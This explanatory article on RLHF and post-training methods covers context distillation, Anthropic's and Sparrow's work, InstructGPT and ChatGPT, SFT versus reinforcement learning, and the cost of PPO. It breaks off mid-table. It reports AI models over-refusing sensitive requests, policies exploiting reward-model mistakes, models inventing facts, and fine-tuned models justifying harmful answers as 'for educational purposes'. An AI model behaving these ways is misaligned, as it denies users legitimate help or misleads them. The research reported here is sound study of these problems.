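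They wanted the model to behave as if the 14 conversations were in its prompt, and used a method they called context distillation. The original model receives the conversations followed by a piece of ordinary text, while a second copy receives only the ordinary text. Training minimises the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, so the second copy learns to predict what the original would predict with the conversations in its prompt. Most of the effect survived, with contractors preferring the prompted model to the distilled one only about 53% of the time.

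Prompting had its own alignment tax, at least for small models. It made them worse at writing Python programs, apparently because the prompt interfered with the task, but it made the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters better at it. Askell and colleagues still expected prompting to have limits, since a prompted model may only imitate a blend of its training text.

Anthropic's researchers also tested when training on comparisons helps. Models trained on comparisons were much better at recognising good answers than models trained to imitate them when quality was a matter of degree, as with summaries. There was little difference when an answer simply passed or failed, as when a program is run against tests. These experiments measured how well models could judge answers, which doesn't show how well they could write them. But reinforcement learning relies on a model that judges answers,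 so the results gave Anthropic a reason to go on to RLHF.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) started with the distilled model. Crowdworkers chatted with it about any text-based task and chose the better of two replies at each turn. The researchers did not separately train the model on written demonstrations. They considered context distillation much closer to prompting, and thought the only essential steps were collecting feedback, training a reward model and reinforcement learning.

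The models that produced the replies improved as the project went on. The distilled model wrote the replies for the first 44,000 helpfulness comparisons. For the next 52,000, it wrote several replies, most often 16, and an early reward model picked the best. The last 22,000 included replies from policies trained by RLHF, which the team replaced roughly once a week for about five weeks. Each time, the team added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model on all of them and then trained a new policy. This was close to the batch method that Ziegler and colleagues had proposed in 2019, with batches small enough for the comparisons to keep up with changes in the policy.

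Weekly retraining was meant to improve the reward model's judgment of very good answers, which were scarce in the early data. To check that fresh comparisons helped, the team trained one policy with 44,000 comparisons from the first stage and another with a mixture of about 15,000 from each of the three stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The test controlled for the amount of data and the training settings, but a third of the mixture came from picking the best of several replies, so weekly retraining cannot account for all of the improvement. The crowdworkers had probably also improved over the project.

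Bai and colleagues also trained their policies with PPO, but with a β of only 0.001, a fiftieth of the value in the 2020 summarisation work. The divergence from the starting model was typically below 100, so this reduced the reward by less than 0.1, and the team thought the penalty might be unnecessary. They did not mix in pretraining text either, and their larger models still did better than the originals on most standard tests.

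### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Anthropic collected its harmlessness data separately. Crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into using toxic language or helping with something like a bank robbery, then chose the *more harmful* of two replies. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting which reply people would find less harmful, and one trained only on harmlessness did much worse than chance at predicting which they would find more helpful. This makes sense because a detailed plan for the robbery is both the more helpful reply and the more harmful one.

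Reward models trained on both kinds of data learned to tell the situations apart, but the policies had more trouble. Early policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. Refusing is easier to learn than helping because the model only has to recognise a harmful request and give a stock reply, while a helpful answer has to be different for every question.

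The data collection method made this worse. Crowdworkers always continued the conversation from the more harmful reply, so the data contained many bad replies and few examples of a thoughtful response to someone with bad intentions. The researchers wanted the model to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation", but the comparisons beyond the first turn didn't show how to do this. They partly corrected the balance by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and recommended that others ask people to choose the best reply instead of the worst.

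The final policies were helpful and much harder to prompt into harmful replies than policies trained on helpfulness alone. Crowdworkers preferred the policies' replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues warned that this might not carry over to real tasks. Crowdworkers did little fact-checking and often preferred replies with web links, even when the links did not work.

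### Picking the best of many answers

Two other assistants also had a reward model pick the best of several answers, as in the 2020 summarisation project. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained GPT-3 at OpenAI to answer questions with a text-only web browser and quote its sources. The model needed SFT because a base model does not know the browser's commands. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 6,000 demonstrations, collected 21,500 comparisons, and tried two ways of using the reward model. When the reward model picked the best of 64 answers from the SFT model, people preferred the result to a single SFT answer 68% of the time. With PPO, they did so 58% of the time, and combining the methods added little to picking the best of 64. Nakano and colleagues suggested several reasons. Sixty-four attempts can visit many more websites, and the reward model can then evaluate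 what they found. The reward model had also been trained mainly on the SFT model's answers, including the best of several, which may have made its mistakes easier for PPO to exploit.

DeepMind's Sparrow improved with both reinforcement learning and choosing the best of several answers. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote 23 rules, such as not offering financial advice, and asked people to trick the assistant into breaking a particular one. One reward model learned which answers people preferred, and another estimated the chance that Sparrow had broken a rule. After training on preferences alone, people liked Sparrow's answers more, but it broke more rules, a result similar to Anthropic's. The best results came from using both rewards in reinforcement learning, with advantage actor-critic in place of PPO,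 and then picking the best of eight answers. That version broke the targeted rule in 8% of the conversations designed to make it do so. Generating the extra answers takes more computation for every reply, whereas Glaese and colleagues note that reinforcement learning requires its computation only once.

### ChatGPT and the standard account

OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default on its API in January 2022, after more than a year of beta testing there. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced the change and called it the first use of the company's alignment research in its product. The post described SFT, reward modelling and PPO, but said in a footnote that the deployed models were trained with a "similar but slightly different" method, which it did not explain.

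Many people missed the footnote. The LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* describes months of discussion that attributed the odd behaviour of one of these models, text-davinci-002, to RLHF, a mistake nobody had corrected. OpenAI later explained that it had trained the model by SFT on human demonstrations and on model-written answers that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. The training data still depended on human judgments, but that step did not use reinforcement learning against a reward model. OpenAI did use PPO to train the successor, text-davinci-003. According to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*, OpenAI's Jan Leike said that people rated this model higher but that it was not fundamentally more capable.

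ChatGPT followed in November 2022. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel credits John Schulman, one of PPO's creators, with leading the work. OpenAI (2022) said that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with small changes to the data:

1. For SFT, human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and could consult suggestions from a model as they wrote. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue.
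2. For the reward model, trainers chatted with the assistant. OpenAI picked one of its messages at random, generated several alternatives and had trainers rank them.
3. PPO then trained the policy on the resulting reward. OpenAI repeated the process several times.

The starting model belonged to the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. OpenAI did not publish the number of trainers or comparisons, the model's size, or the strength of any KL penalty, so outsiders could follow the outline of the method but not reproduce the result.

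OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but false answers, and explained why this was hard to fix with either kind of training. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against, and training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered correctly. Supervised fine-tuning could mislead the model because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, but trainers wrote answers based on what a person knew. ChatGPT was also wordy, which OpenAI attributed to over-optimisation and to trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more thorough.

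The InstructGPT paper gave the details that the ChatGPT announcement left out, and its diagram of SFT, reward modelling and PPO became the usual explanation of how developers turn a language model into an assistant. *Lecture 1* of the RLHF Book presents ChatGPT as the point at which RLHF made models easier to use, with more direct and better formatted answers. The lecture now outlines post-training as instruction tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

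## Why reinforcement learning follows supervised fine-tuning

InstructGPT and ChatGPT both learned from example answers before they learned from comparisons. Developers might skip the examples if comparisons can teach a model to write better answers than its examples, or stop after supervised fine-tuning if good examples are enough. Researchers have given several reasons for keeping both stages, and controlled experiments since 2024 have supported some of these reasons better than others.

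### Answers worth comparing

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only answers that the policy produces. Suppose one answer in 10,000 from a base model is acceptable. If developers sample four answers to a prompt, the chance that at least one is acceptable is 1 − 0.9999⁴, or 0.04%. Labelers would read about 2,500 sets of four for every good answer they found. If SFT raises the share of acceptable answers to 30%, the chance rises to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Almost all of the sets with a good answer would also contain a bad one to compare it with.

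This reason applies to any reward, but it is stronger for automatic checks than for human preferences. A person can usually say which of two bad answers is less bad, so the reward model can learn something even from bad answers. A program that awards 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else gives all wrong answers the same score, so the policy learns nothing from a set with no correct answer. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, calls this the "Reward = 0 Cold-Start Problem" and recommends SFT first.

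Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tried to train Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model from Meta, on a card game with reinforcement learning but without any SFT. Every run failed because the base model wrote long, rambling responses in which the checking program could not find an answer to reward.

SFT also supplies the reference model for the KL penalty. Raising the total probability of acceptable answers from 0.0001 to 0.3 takes a divergence of at least 2.15 from the base model. The penalty would include that shift if the base model were the reference, but using the SFT model limits it to changes made after SFT. The difference is small, however, because at the β of 0.05 that OpenAI used for summaries in 2020, a divergence of 2.15 would lower the reward by about 0.11 points.

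The more important reason to anchor the policy to the SFT model is to keep its outputs close to the kind of text the reward model has learned to score. This reason applies only to learned rewards, because a program that checks a sum is just as reliable on text unlike anything the SFT model would write.

### What examples leave out

Good demonstrations are expensive, and supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to write only as well as the people who wrote them. Reinforcement learning can reward outputs that are better than the demonstrations. The reward can come from human comparisons of outputs, as it did when OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts, or from automatic checks.

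Goldberg (2023) was puzzled about why supervised fine-tuning (SFT) wasn't enough. One common argument is that SFT pushes the model towards a single wording and penalises others that are just as good. He found this intuitive but unconvincing, since SFT works well in practice. He gave more weight to the argument that SFT shows the model only correct answers, while reinforcement learning also marks some of its own answers as wrong. This difference is large in learning theory. A pupil may learn a false rule if the teacher leaves out important examples, but will discover the mistake if they can try out answers and have them marked.

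### Imitating facts the model does not know

Goldberg's main argument came from a talk by OpenAI's John Schulman. As The Decoder reported it, Schulman compared a language model's knowledge to a graph of facts learned in pretraining, and fine-tuning to learning a procedure for reading answers off that graph. If an example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and gives the answer "Sci-Fi", a model that already knows this learns to report what it knows. If another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, a model that has never come across *Solo* learns to give a name when it doesn't know one, even though the example is correct. OpenAI had noted the same difficulty when it released ChatGPT. It arises because the people who write the examples don't know which facts the model has learned.

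Goldberg added that memorising the answer about the film does little harm, but a model that generalises from it learns to make things up. Under reinforcement learning, invented answers are usually wrong and earn low scores, so the policy eventually does better by relying on what it knows or abstaining. He suggested a high reward for correct answers, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for wrong answers.

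For example, suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −3 for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p − 3(1 − p) for answering. This is above 0 only when p is more than 75%, so the best policy is to answer above that threshold and abstain below it. If the reward for a wrong answer is also 0, guessing never lowers the expected reward. Consistent with this, *TruthRL* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on plain right-or-wrong rewards can make a model correct more often and still fail to prevent invented answers.

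The policy must also sometimes output "I don't know" before reinforcement learning can reward that answer, and a base model may never do so. Goldberg therefore proposed starting with some SFT on examples of abstaining. Schulman similarly described a division in which imitation can teach a model how to express doubt and reinforcement learning can teach it when to do so.

The case for using reinforcement learning to stop models from making things up is much weaker when the reward comes from human preferences than when something can check the facts. According to The Decoder, Schulman acknowledged that a reward model trained on rankings gives little sense of how much better one answer is than another, and that labelers may lack the information to check a statement. They reward "what's convincing, what sounds right".

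Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the part of the argument about SFT. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, thousands of factual questions, repeating each one many times with different prompts. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered the question about it correctly, then fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

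The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. A copy trained only on unknown facts answered 37.5% of new questions correctly when training stopped at the best point, and 25.8% after 50 passes through the data. Between those two points, its accuracy on questions that the base model had always answered correctly fell from 96% to 56%. Across all the mixtures, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts the model had learned.

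So Schulman and Goldberg were right about the danger, but reinforcement learning isn't the only remedy. Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, and so did filtering out the unknown facts. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) applies the same idea to ordinary instruction data. It classifies each claim in an example answer as known or unknown to the base model and changes the answer accordingly. This reduced invented claims and preserved the model's general abilities.

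Reinforcement learning has done better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in direct comparisons, though the rewards in the two studies described here did not come from people's preferences. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), SFT on unusually accurate answers lowered the rate of invented claims in long answers from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, by only 1.0 points. Reinforcement learning with a reward that checked answers against retrieved documents lowered it more than any other method tested, and the model learned to abstain. *Features as Rewards* (2026) reports that SFT achieved less than a third of the reduction that reinforcement learning did, but the SFT result came from a single run with far less training data.

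### Whether imitation teaches rules

Chu and colleagues asked whether the two methods differ in how well a model handles changed rules. In their card game, the model gets four cards and must write an equation that uses each once to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included this rule. In a second task, the model navigated city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and was tested with turns such as "left".

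After initial SFT, one copy of the model continued with SFT and another was trained with PPO, each using the same amount of computation. The table shows the share of card problems solved and the share of navigation steps taken correctly under the changed rules.

| Task | Starting checkpoint | More reinforcement learning | More SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
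| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Reinforcement learning's gains on the card task were modest, and most of the contrast in the title's well-known slogan, that SFT memorises and reinforcement learning generalises, comes from the collapse of SFT. The gains also depended on letting the model revise its answer after a program had checked it. The improvement was about 0.5 points with one check per problem and 6.0 points with ten.

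Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse on the card game and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and looked for its cause. In one test, the prompt told the model to answer with numbers, while the program accepted only the old commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". The SFT models did nearly as well as they had in training. They could still solve the puzzle, but they ignored the new instructions because the instructions had never varied during training. When the researchers replaced the commands with random words in each training example, the models learned to follow the instructions. When the examples also included worked reasoning, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on both tasks.

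Later work found other flaws in the early comparisons. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), Ren, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics, but its scores in other areas had risen little or fallen, as earlier studies had found. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on a programming test and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions. Training on poor solutions lowered scores on most tests, and weaker base models copied the length of the solutions without learning the reasoning. The training also made models more likely to give harmful answers, which they justified in their reasoning as being "for educational purposes".

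Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, pointed out that reinforcement learning usually gets more data than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In their setup, reinforcement learning used eight answers to each problem, while SFT used one correct answer. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on twelve other reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT on one answer per problem fell short. Giving SFT the same number of correct answers, about 39,000, nearly closed the gap. Adding about 98,000 answers with wrong final results closed it, perhaps because many of those contain sound intermediate steps.

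These rebuttals show that SFT can generalise, but they don't make reinforcement learning dispensable, because SFT relied on answers from models already trained with it. Lin and colleagues took their worked solutions from a model that had been through reinforcement learning on the same tasks. In the best mixture that Hou and colleagues found, which beat reinforcement learning, 90% of the answers came from such a model. All of this work used tasks with checkable answers, so it doesn't settle which method better teaches a model to be tactful or clear.

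### Learning without forgetting

A final stage should improve a model without undoing the stages before it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of copies with different settings, some with SFT and some with reinforcement learning on a success-or-failure reward. They compared copies that had learned the new task equally well.

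With reinforcement learning, language models' scores on unrelated tests hardly changed as the new skill improved. With SFT, old skills got worse as the new one improved, most sharply in mathematics. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task, which explained 96% of the variation in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. Reinforcement learning kept the model close to the original even though the researchers used no KL penalty.

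Reinforcement learning can make a model as accurate as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) would while changing it less. Suppose a model gives correct answer A half the time, an equally correct answer B 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. Reinforcement learning samples the model's own answers and rewards A and B equally. If it removes the wrong answers and keeps the ratio of A to B, the model gives A 83% of the time and B 17%, with a KL divergence of 0.51 from the original. SFT on examples that always give B produces an equally accurate model, but with a divergence of 2.30.

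The advantage therefore comes from the answers that a model trains on. In the image experiment, when Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT with the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions, the model forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. When they used SFT on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning, the new model forgot roughly as much as the one that produced the answers. Negative feedback, which Goldberg had thought important, wasn't responsible for this benefit, because a version of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and ignored wrong ones also stayed close to the original model.

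This gives developers a good reason to put reinforcement learning late, but the reason is weaker when the reward is learned from human preferences. InstructGPT scored lower on several public tests after PPO, even with a KL penalty. One likely reason is that a success-or-failure reward stops rising once the answer is right, whereas a learned reward can keep rising as the policy moves further from the supervised model.

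### Why a reward model can help

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or new answers from the policy. In theory, training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning should have no advantage over this, because neither the reward model nor the policy's answers that it scores add any information about people's preferences that wasn't already in the comparisons.

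In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that training a policy directly on preference comparisons and training it through a reward model lead to the same policy under ideal conditions. The main condition is that the policy and the reward model can represent exactly the same set of preferences. They then tested both routes on OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries, starting from the same SFT models. In the direct route, they trained policies with DPO on the recorded comparisons. In the other, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and the policy was trained with DPO on the best and worst. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the results.

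Training with the reward model did better by 10 to 12 percentage points, whether it used all the comparisons or only a small fraction. Extra training steps did not account for the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, which is evidence against the idea that freshly sampled answers are useful only because there are more of them.

The explanation that survived Swamy and colleagues' tests is that judging text is simpler than writing it. In their maze example, judging a path only requires knowing that it should reach the exit without crossing a wall, while walking the maze from any position requires knowing the right direction at every junction. A limited set of comparisons may be enough to learn the simple judgment, and reinforcement learning can then search for a policy that satisfies it. Direct training has to learn the harder skill from the same data.

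This explanation predicts that the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing, and it did so in two experiments. When the summaries were only two words long, the reward model improved the result by about one point at most. When the score was overlap with a particular human-written summary, judging well required already knowing that summary, and the reward model didn't improve the result. The explanation fits all of these results, but the researchers describe it only as the one with the least evidence against it. It applies to learned rewards in particular, because with an automatic check, developers already have the judge and don't need to infer it from data.

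These results give a reason to follow SFT with reinforcement learning on a learned reward. They don't show that comparisons can replace examples, because every policy in this study began with SFT.

### When SFT does too much, or most of the work

SFT can also hinder reinforcement learning. If it makes a model follow one approach in 999 answers out of 1,000, a set of four samples will include a different approach only 0.4% of the time, so reinforcement learning will seldom reveal whether the alternative is better. Chu and colleagues saw an extreme case when they started reinforcement learning from a checkpoint with too much SFT. The model kept applying the old card values, and reinforcement learning could not restore its performance under the new ones.

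Some models skip SFT, such as DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned to reason from automatic rewards alone. Chu and colleagues' own runs without SFT failed, but they see no contradiction because the base models were different. If a base model already gives some correct answers in a readable form, RL can reinforce those answers without SFT. Whether such a model would still benefit from SFT first depends on the quality of its samples.

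Researchers also disagree about how much SFT contributes. One view, associated with the 2023 LIMA experiment, is that it mainly teaches a model the format of a good answer. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Amazon's account of post-training an open model, calls SFT "a capability-building stage, not a warm-up". The team used 9 million examples, compared with about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT. They wanted the model to have broad skills and a stable format before reinforcement learning, so that rewards would refine its behaviour instead of teaching it from scratch.

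One SFT model scored 90.8% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, against 84.2% for the finished model from the base model's developer. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems then raised its score on graduate-level science questions from 68.2% to 73.5%, but its AIME score slipped to 88.0%, a difference of less than one problem out of 30. At least on competition mathematics, SFT had already produced the gains that people often credit to reinforcement learning.

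## How online policy optimisation works and what it costs

Online reinforcement learning takes much more computing power than SFT. One example is PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT and ChatGPT. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for tasks such as controlling simulated robots and playing Atari games.

### One step of PPO

To train InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues repeated the following loop about 500 times.

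1. The policy wrote answers to a batch of 512 prompts.
2. The reward model read each finished answer and gave it one score, which counted as the reward for the last token.
3. The reference model calculated the probability that it would have given each token. The system subtracted β × log(policy probability / reference probability) from that token's reward, with β at 0.02.
4. A value model predicted, at every point in the answer, how much reward was still to come. From these predictions the system estimated each token's advantage, which is how much better the token was than what the policy would typically have written there.
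5. The system made tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. It also corrected the value model's predictions. It worked through the 512 answers in eight groups of 64 and used each answer once.

The penalty on a single token is small. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25, the penalty is 0.02 × ln(0.5 / 0.25), or about 0.014.

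The value model is the least obvious part. It is another language model built like the reward model, and Ouyang and colleagues started theirs as a copy of it. PPO needs it because the score arrives only at the end, when nothing indicates which of several hundred tokens deserve the credit. With no discount for later rewards, the calculation is

error at a token = its reward + prediction after it − prediction before it

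advantage = its own error + λ × next error + λ² × the error after that, and so on

where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. Suppose an answer of three tokens earns a score of 1.0, and the KL penalties are small enough to ignore.

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward before the token | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Advantage, λ = 0 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| Advantage, λ = 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
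| Advantage, λ = 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

At λ = 0, PPO discourages the second token only because the value model's prediction fell after it, even though the answer ended well. At λ = 1, the advantage is the final score minus the prediction. A low λ makes the estimates less noisy but lets the value model's errors affect training. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tried four values of λ on Meta's Llama-7B. The reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell with each reduction, so the value model's token-by-token predictions seem to have done more harm than good.

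### Clipping

Generating answers is expensive, so PPO takes several small updates from each batch. After the first update, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. Schulman and colleagues observed that repeated updates on the same samples often changed a policy so much that they ruined it. Their remedy uses the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the policy wrote it:

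objective = the smaller of ratio × advantage and clipped ratio × advantage

The clipped ratio stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, or between 0.8 and 1.2 with the ε of 0.2 used for InstructGPT. The table shows an example token that had a probability of 0.10 when the policy generated it.

| Advantage | Current probability | Ratio | Unclipped | Clipped | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
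| +0.5 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| −0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| −0.5 | 0.15 | 1.5 | −0.75 | −0.60 | −0.75 |

In the second row, the good token has already become 50% more likely. Raising its probability further leaves the objective at 0.60, so this token no longer pushes the policy to change. The third row shows the same effect for a bad token that has already become much less likely. In the last row, a bad token has become *more* likely, perhaps as a side effect of other updates. The unclipped figure is the smaller one in this case, so the token still pushes the policy to undo the change.

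Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the version that generated the current batch, a reference that changes with every batch, while the KL penalty limits its total drift from the frozen SFT model.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that 0 was a random policy and 1 the best result. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit, though the second average was negative because of a collapse on one task. Language models after SFT are much less fragile. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected fewer than 5% of the terms in a typical batch and that removing it did no harm. This is unsurprising with settings like InstructGPT's, since eight small updates give the policy little time to drift.

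### Memory for four models

PPO normally keeps four models loaded: the policy, the value model, the reference model and the reward model. Their memory needs depend on whether training changes them. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, count 16 bytes for each parameter of a model in training. Two hold the parameter as a 16-bit number and two hold its gradient, the direction in which to change it. The other 12 belong to Adam, the usual optimiser, which keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the parameter and two running averages of past gradients. A frozen model needs only the two bytes for the parameter itself. For models with 7 billion parameters, the arithmetic is

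| Model | In training? | Bytes per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Yes | 16 | 112 GB |
| Value model | Yes | 16 | 112 GB |
| Reference model | No | 2 | 14 GB |
| Reward model | No | 2 | 14 GB |
| Total for PPO | | | 252 GB |

SFT needs only the memory in the first row. Nvidia's A100, a common GPU for this work in 2023, has at most 80 GB, so SFT takes at least two A100s and PPO at least four.

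Both figures leave out the intermediate results, or activations, that training has to store. Rajbhandari and colleagues report that activations take about 60 GB for a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, trained on a batch of 32 sequences of about 1,000 tokens each. Recalculating most of them when needed cuts this to 8 GB but increases computation by a third. Generation also needs a cache of results from earlier tokens, so that the model doesn't reprocess the whole answer for every new token.

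Developers can reduce the total memory needed in several ways. Four models with 175 billion parameters each would take 6,300 GB. Ouyang and colleagues used a value model and a reward model with 6 billion parameters each, which reduces the total to about 3,260 GB. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes open-source training software that moves the optimiser's data into ordinary computer memory, and gives settings for training a 70-billion-parameter model on 16 A100s. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model.

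### Why generation takes most of the time

A language model can process all the tokens of an answer at once during training because the text already exists, but it has to generate them one at a time. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023), an RLHF system from Microsoft, used prompts and answers of 256 tokens each. Generating an answer therefore took 256 passes through the policy, while training on it took a couple of passes over all 512 tokens.

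Each of those 256 passes does little arithmetic, but the GPU still has to read every parameter from memory. For a 7-billion-parameter model, that is 14 GB per pass. A GPU that reads 2,000 GB a second needs at least 7 milliseconds per pass, or 1.8 seconds for the full answer, however fast it can multiply. Generating many answers in parallel lets them share each read, but every answer needs its own cache, and the other three models take up memory that could hold more caches.

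Yao and colleagues calculated that generation made up about 20% of the computation in their pipeline but could take a large part of the time. On eight A100s, SFT of a 13-billion-parameter model took 2.5 hours, training a small reward model took 15 minutes, and reinforcement learning took 10.8 hours.

Hu and colleagues found that generation took 80% of the time when they profiled PPO on Llama 2 7B. Their benchmarks of two complete systems allow a closer look. These are the shares of total time that generation took for a batch of 1,024 prompts:

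| Policy size | OpenRLHF | DeepSpeed-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 56% | 69% |
| 13 billion | 61% | 75% |
| 34 billion | 47% | 48% |
| 70 billion | 50% | 33% |

OpenRLHF generates answers with vLLM, a program built for fast generation, which probably explains why generation's share of the time for its 7-billion-parameter model is below the 80% in the profile. DeepSpeed-Chat had the lowest share, 33%, because its other stages had slowed down even more than generation. It took 58 minutes to generate that batch, against 38 for OpenRLHF.

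Other measurements are broadly similar. *RLHFSpec* (2025) reports that generation takes more than 68.4% of the time. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which became the open-source framework veRL, reports 58.9%, but for generating answers and training the policy together. Generation thus takes most of the time in many systems, but its share varies.

Uneven answer lengths add to the delay. If 511 answers in a batch stop by 200 tokens and one runs to 1,000, the last 800 passes extend only that answer. The GPUs do almost no useful work during those passes, and in a synchronous system the next update can't begin until the long answer is finished.

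### A small share of a large bill

Ouyang and colleagues reported the computation for their largest models in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a quadrillion operations per second for a day. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, SFT took 4.9, and PPO with pretraining text mixed in took 60. Part of that 60 went to ordinary next-token training, since the team used eight pretraining examples for every answer the policy generated.

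PPO used about 1.6% as much compute as pretraining GPT-3. The researchers concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training a larger model. This was a strong argument for OpenAI because it had already paid for GPT-3.

An outside group could download a pretrained base model, so the relevant comparison was between PPO and SFT, and PPO took 12 times as much computation. A GPU that sustained a tenth of a petaflop per second would finish InstructGPT's SFT in 49 days and its PPO in 600. Sixty-four such GPUs could do the PPO run in under ten days, but few groups had software that would use them efficiently. Yao and colleagues estimated in 2023 that existing RLHF systems often achieved less than 5% of what the hardware could do.

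Counting operations also understates the cost, because a GPU costs as much per hour when waiting for data from memory as when multiplying. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, gives the same caution about figures for recent runs, in which reinforcement learning spends so much time sampling that its share of GPU-hours is larger than its share of operations.

A small group can complete a 600-GPU-day run slowly on a few machines, but it can't make up for a shortage of memory as easily, because all four models have to fit in memory before the run can start. PPO also has many settings to adjust. Ahmadian and colleagues describe tuning it as a job for people with niche expertise, and each failed attempt means another run.

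Better software removed some of these obstacles fairly quickly. Yao and colleagues put the reinforcement learning stage for a 13-billion-parameter model at nine hours and $290 on eight rented A100s, and for a 66-billion-parameter model at about two days and $1,620. These prices assume a reward model with only 350 million parameters, a single pass through about 132,000 prompts and no failed runs, and they leave out the cost of human comparisons. The team was testing speed and did not measure how much the models improved.

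### Doing without the value model

The value model predicts the expected reward. The system has to train it as well as the policy, and it takes as much memory as the policy when the two are the same size. The system can avoid this extra training and memory use by sampling several answers to the same prompt from the policy and comparing each answer's reward with the others'.

Ahmadian and colleagues did this with REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that treats the whole answer as one action. In their leave-one-out version,

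advantage of an answer = its reward − average reward of the other answers

The update multiplies this advantage by the gradient of the whole answer's log-probability. The reward already includes the KL penalty. As Lambert explains, leaving an answer's own reward out of the average keeps that average independent of the answer, so the update remains correct on average.

Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek proposed group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It uses the average of the whole group and then divides by the spread:

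advantage of an answer = (its reward − group average) / group standard deviation

GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio but adds the KL penalty to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. For example, four answers with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6 have an average reward of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.87.

| Reward | Leave-one-out advantage | GRPO advantage |
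|---|---|---|
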